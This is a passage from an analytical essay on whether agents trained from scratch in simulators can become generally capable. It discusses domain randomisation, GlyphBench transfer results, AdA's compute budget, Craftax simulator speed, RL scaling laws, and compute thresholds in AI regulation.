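Transfer to a robot is difficult for a different reason. The task may be the same in the simulator and in reality, but the simulator never reproduces friction, weight, lighting or camera position exactly. A policy that depends on the simulator's errors will fail on the real robot.

The standard remedy is domain randomisation, the same random choice of settings that served as a simple baseline for generating mazes. Here the aim is to make reality look like one more variation. The policy tries to maximise its average return over many versions of the simulator:

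J(π) = average over φ of [return of policy π in a simulator with settings φ]

Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark. If friction in the simulator is always 0.5, the robot can learn one push of the right strength. On a real floor with friction of 0.4, the box will slide too far. If the simulator instead picks a value between 0.2 and 0.8 each time, no single push works, so the robot has to watch the box and correct its movement. It can then cope with a floor at 0.4 without anyone measuring it.

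Varying a simulator's settings during training, such as floor friction, works best when the real value lies inside the range used. A floor covered in oil may be unlike any the robot trained on. A wider range covers more floors but makes training harder, and it can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out.

World Labs, a company that builds models of 3D worlds, trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on several kinds of physical robot, in some cases for hours (*Building Worlds That Train Robots*, 2026). Its engineers record a real task, including the robot, the objects and demonstrations of the work, and rebuild it as a simulation. They then vary the appearance, clutter, physics, camera angle and starting position of the robot.

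One task was to pack a box using two arms. To check the simulation, the engineers played the same sequence of movements in simulation and on the real robot, without letting the robot correct itself, and the objects' motions matched closely. World Labs also found that simulated tests could predict which policies would do better on the hardware and where they would fail. That could save a lot of robot time, even for teams that train on real data.

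Together with LocoFormer, whose controller kept a real robot walking with a locked knee, this is good evidence that simulated practice can produce useful physical skill. It isn't evidence that games can, because the engineers built each simulation to match the job. Clune, by contrast, expected a generally intelligent agent to adjust to a robot body without special techniques. A fairer test of his idea would be to put an agent trained on many unrelated simulated tasks into a robot and give it a short time to practise.

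### Reasoning outside games

The clearest experiment on transfer to written reasoning is in *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), which converts hundreds of small games into text by drawing each scene as a grid of symbols with a legend. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small pretrained language model, by reinforcement learning on 100 of these games for 100 updates of 1,024 attempts each. For comparison, they used the same learning method to train one copy of the model on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems.

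All the copies then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. None of these questions was in the game training:

| Further training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming problems | 58.98% |
| Mathematics problems | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

A gain of 7.4 points over the original model is substantial, given that the model never had to write a solution to an algebra problem during game training. The lead over mathematics training is much smaller, at 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for uncertainty about the questions but not for variation between training runs, since Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared one trained model of each kind. A second run could plausibly reverse the order. The mathematics model also levelled off quickly on its 100 problems,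 so the experiment doesn't show that games work better than a full course of mathematical training.

Some Reasoning Gym questions are games, but these don't explain the improvement. In an evaluation with a shorter limit on answer length, accuracy on the 23 types of question that weren't games rose from 48.5% to 58.1%. Answer length may matter more, since the gain was 9.2 points with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 7.4 points with about 32,000. Part of what the model learned may have been to finish its answer within the limit.

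The improvement was also far from general. Game practice helped with short puzzles, but these results show no clear gain in competition mathematics or programming. The model's score on recent competition mathematics went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, it went from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a harder set of software tasks from 8.0% to 8.9%. None of these changes is clearly different from zero.

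Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite other experiments in which skill from games carried over. In ViGaL, practice at visual arcade games improved a model's scores on MathVista and MMMU, two tests of reasoning about images. In other work, training on the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris helped a model with planning problems and with WebShop, a simulated online shop.

These results come from models that could already read and reason. Qwen3.5-4B answered more than half the Reasoning Gym questions before it played any games, so practice may have taught it new ways to reason or made it better at using those it had learned from text. XLand's agents couldn't attempt the questions, so comparing them with a language model on algebra would mostly test whether they can read.

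### Environments as a later stage of training

The strongest general agents of late 2026 are pretrained language models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning, largely in software environments. Software suits this training because an agent can make a change, run the tests and find out whether it worked without waiting for a person to judge. Formal proofs suited AlphaProof for the same reason.

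Variety seems to matter there too. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates new worlds, such as another app or software project, from new structures within a world the agent already knows. Training on more varied structures improved agents' results in software projects and apps they had never seen. This result fits the advocates' claim about breadth, in a setting much closer to paid work than XLand. But developers can obtain only a limited number of real software worlds, a constraint XLand didn't have.

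Such agents can do a much wider range of tasks than any agent trained in only one simulator. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 a single prompt, and the model wrote the first version of a playable first-person shooter in about eight hours without human feedback. The same model scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

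This is strong evidence that environments are valuable after pretraining. It also weakens the practical case for starting with random weights, since developers have an alternative that works. But it doesn't test whether pretraining was necessary, because all of these agents had first learned from human text. We can't infer from their final abilities what the same environments would have taught a network that hadn't. Player-1's comparison comes closest to separating the stages, but it removed only the recorded play and kept the pretrained model.

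ARC-AGI-3 would allow a fairer test, because its games contain no language. Researchers could train an agent from random weights on a huge range of generated grid games, give it a long memory as DeepMind did with AdA, and then test it on the benchmark's unseen games. A high score would show that an agent can learn to handle unfamiliar environments without human text. A low score would be harder to interpret, since the cause might be the lack of text, too few kinds of practice games, or too little training.

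## What the route has cost and what scaling it would take

The agents trained from scratch so far may have stayed narrow because they were trained too little, since none has been trained with nearly as much computation as a leading language model. If so, a much larger training run should produce a more general agent, but if the idea itself is wrong, it will only produce a better player of the same simulated games.

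### What AdA and XLand used

AdA's main training run lasted 100 billion steps, equal to about 420 years of continuous play. Its simulator updates 30 times a second and the agent sees every fourth update, so the agent takes 7.5 steps a second.

A common rule of thumb says that training a transformer takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per step, two to compute the output and four to work out how to correct the weights. AdA's transformer had 169 million parameters:

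6 × 169 million × 100 billion ≈ 10²⁰ operations

This estimate is too low. The transformer held less than half of the network's 353 million parameters. The rest of the network includes the image encoder, which reuses the same weights all over the picture and so performs many more than six operations per parameter. It also includes the part that predicts the next few steps, which runs four times for each real step. The rule of thumb also ignores the cost of choosing actions. An appendix to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives fuller estimates per step, which lead to these totals if the agent acts once for each step it learns from:

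| What the estimate covers | Operations per step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, transformer only | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Learning, whole network | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Choosing actions | 17.6 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Learning and choosing actions | 20.8 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ |

The smaller agent that served as AdA's teacher added only about 10²⁰ operations. The figure for choosing actions is suspiciously high, since choosing an action doesn't involve correcting any weights and should take fewer operations than learning. Bauer and colleagues suspect that their chips ran this part inefficiently, because the network acts one step at a time but learns from 80 steps together. A more efficient program might have needed well under 10²¹ operations in all. None of these figures includes the simulator.

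Stooke and colleagues trained each of the original XLand agents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at about 50,000 steps a second. At that speed, the 200 billion steps of the last generation take about 46 days, or 370 chip-days per agent. The whole project used much more, because they trained five generations with several agents in each. AdA and its teacher trained for five weeks on 64 chips, or about 2,200 chip-days.

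### Why the simulator limits speed

During pretraining, a language model learns from text that already exists, so the hardware can process a whole passage at once. An agent has to act before it can see what happens next, and the simulator has to compute the physics and render the image at every step. If the simulator takes nine milliseconds per step and the network takes one, even an infinitely fast network would shorten the step by only 10%.

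Researchers usually compensate for this by running many copies of the simulator at once. But simulators have traditionally run on ordinary processors while the network runs on a graphics processor or similar accelerator, and passing every observation and action between the two takes time. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) removed this delay for one kind of game. They rewrote Crafter, the simplified Minecraft that OMNI used, so that the game and the learning algorithm both run on the accelerator, with up to 4,096 copies of the game in parallel. The new version ran 257 times as fast as the original. They also built a harder game, Craftax, with nine floors of monsters, spells and potions, which ran 169 times as fast as the original Crafter.

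An agent can now practise Craftax for a billion steps in about an hour on a single graphics processor. A person would take over six years to play that many steps. At the agent's rate, 100 billion steps would take about four days. This speed has made large experiments possible for university researchers, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) credits such simulators with revolutionising the field.

Much of the speed comes from keeping the world simple, though. Craftax is a flat grid, and its standard agents receive a coded list of what is nearby. Giving them images instead makes the game about ten times slower. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) reports that adding written instructions to the simpler version cut its speed from 44,630 steps a second to about 9,100 on the same type of processor. In a test on one machine, *CrafterDojo* (2025) found the simpler version substantially faster than Minecraft.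 Commercial games are even more demanding, since each running copy needs its own graphics processor.

Reducing the compute needed for practice was also not enough. In the simpler game, a standard algorithm earned about 90% of the maximum reward within an hour. In Craftax itself, Matthews and colleagues tried several methods, including ones that reward curiosity or choose the training levels, but these made little progress in a billion steps. One of the game's designers, who knew its rules well and could pause to think, completed every achievement after about five hours of play.

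### The gap to language models

For comparison, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them much less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the announcement.

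AdA used 2 × 10²¹ operations, about a fifty-thousandth of 10²⁶. Since 10²⁶ is an upper limit, the gap is smaller for most Claude models, but even a model trained with a tenth as much would have used about 5,000 times as much computation as AdA. AdA is three years older than these models, which explains some of the gap, but the gap is still large enough that AdA's failure to become generally capable is weak evidence of what the same approach could do with as much computation as a language model.

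The two budgets also cover different things. A language model starts with a record of what people have discovered, and its developers don't have to pay for the centuries of experience behind that record. An agent trained from scratch has to produce all its experience in the simulator. It might therefore need more computation to reach the same ability, although comparing the two approaches at equal computation would still be a fair test of which is cheaper.

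Companies have also had good reason to be more willing to pay for large language models. They can track pretraining with a single number, the model's error in predicting text, which falls fairly smoothly as training grows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls this number an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can therefore train several small models and estimate how much better a large one will be. Reinforcement learning has had no measure as dependable, so a run a thousand times larger has been much riskier.

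### Predicting a larger run

The best recent attempt to make such predictions comes from Google DeepMind. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in Craftax and in Starpilot, a shooting game from Procgen. They used small runs to predict the best network size, the learning settings and the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation.

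Average reward was a poor guide because it rises unevenly. In Craftax, for example, an agent may improve for a long time before it survives in the dungeon, where the larger rewards are. Zheng and colleagues instead gave each agent an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. They tested all the agents on the same 1,024 generated levels and counted a win for whichever agent earned more on a level. In Craftax, the best rating for a given amount of computation C roughly followed a straight line:

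rating = 224 × log₁₀ C − 1,987

Each tenfold increase in computation should therefore add 224 points, enough for the larger agent to beat the smaller one on about 78% of levels. The line came from runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations, and the larger runs tested it:

| Operations | Predicted rating | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

These are good predictions by the standards of reinforcement learning. But the measured rating rose by only 98 points over the last tenfold increase, less than half the predicted gain. A lead of 98 points means winning about 64% of levels. Two measurements can't show whether progress was slowing or the results were noisy. In Starpilot, the same increase added 202 points, closer to the predicted 241. Neither line can continue forever, because two perfect players would tie on every level.

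The largest Craftax run earned 54% of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6% for the previous best result the researchers cite. It took 135 billion steps, more than AdA's main run, but used only 10¹⁹ operations because its network was so small. Scaling up a simple algorithm evidently works in this game, but better methods matter at least as much. Cornelisse's agent, which also learned Craftax without human data, reached 71% after 20 billion steps, about a seventh as many.

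Larger networks didn't always help. The larger of two Craftax networks did better at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same computation. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment. An open-ended curriculum could make such reversals more common because it keeps changing which skills are worth having.

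Some of the trouble with large networks may come from poor designs. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that adding parameters in reinforcement learning often makes agents worse, and lists several remedies, such as removing some of the network's connections during training. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports that, in three simulated environments, going from four layers to eight helped more than making a four-layer network much wider. These results favour the view that this kind of training can be scaled but researchers haven't yet learned how.

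### Whether scaling would close the gap

AdA's results are the main evidence that more computation would make an agent trained from scratch more adaptable. Its scores rose with network size and memory length, and were still rising when training stopped after five weeks. Bauer and colleagues describe the trend for network size as covering two to three orders of magnitude, but their transformers ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a factor of 44, which is less than two orders of magnitude. Memory length varied by a factor of seven, so extending these trends to 50,000 times the computation would be a guess.

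The trends also cover only XLand tasks, so even if they continued, they wouldn't show whether a larger agent could use a spreadsheet or play Minecraft. The Craftax results have the same limit.

Scaling up AdA gives a rough estimate of what a run of 10²⁶ operations would involve. In Craftax, it was best to use somewhat more of any added computation for extra steps than for a larger network. If the same split applied to AdA, which is far from certain, the network would need about 100 times as many operations per step and the agent would train for about 480 times as many steps. That is 48 trillion steps, or 200,000 years of play. At the 41,000 or so steps a second that AdA's system managed, the run would last 37 years. Finishing in four weeks would take about 20 million steps a second in a 3D world with images.

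Training for more steps in the same world probably wouldn't be enough, since larger networks stopped helping when AdA agents trained only in an empty room. A much larger run would also need a richer world, and richer worlds are slower to simulate.

Work on this approach has used little computation by current standards, but the evidence doesn't support just repeating AdA on a larger scale. A more informative experiment would train agents from scratch in several very different simulators, at several compute budgets, and test them in a simulator left out of training. Ineffable Intelligence could afford this experiment with its $1.1 billion. If scores in the held-out simulator rose steadily with computation, the case for a very large run would be much stronger. If they stayed flat while scores in the training simulators rose, more computation alone would be unlikely to help.

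### Rules based on training computation

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and past agents trained from scratch fall far below the usual thresholds. According to IT之家, Anthropic treated 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, and since June 2026 has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ because the higher one can miss capable models. AdA used about a five-thousandth of the lower figure. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests limiting the computation that companies use to make AI more capable, and treats activities that use little of it as negligible, which would probably include a run of AdA's size. Nobody knows whether a generally capable agent trained from scratch would also fall below such limits. The answer could depend partly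 on what regulators count, since choosing actions accounts for about five sixths of AdA's estimated total, and that total excludes the simulator's work. McCandlish argues that rules should also consider what a model can do, which would cover a capable agent however little computation it took to train.
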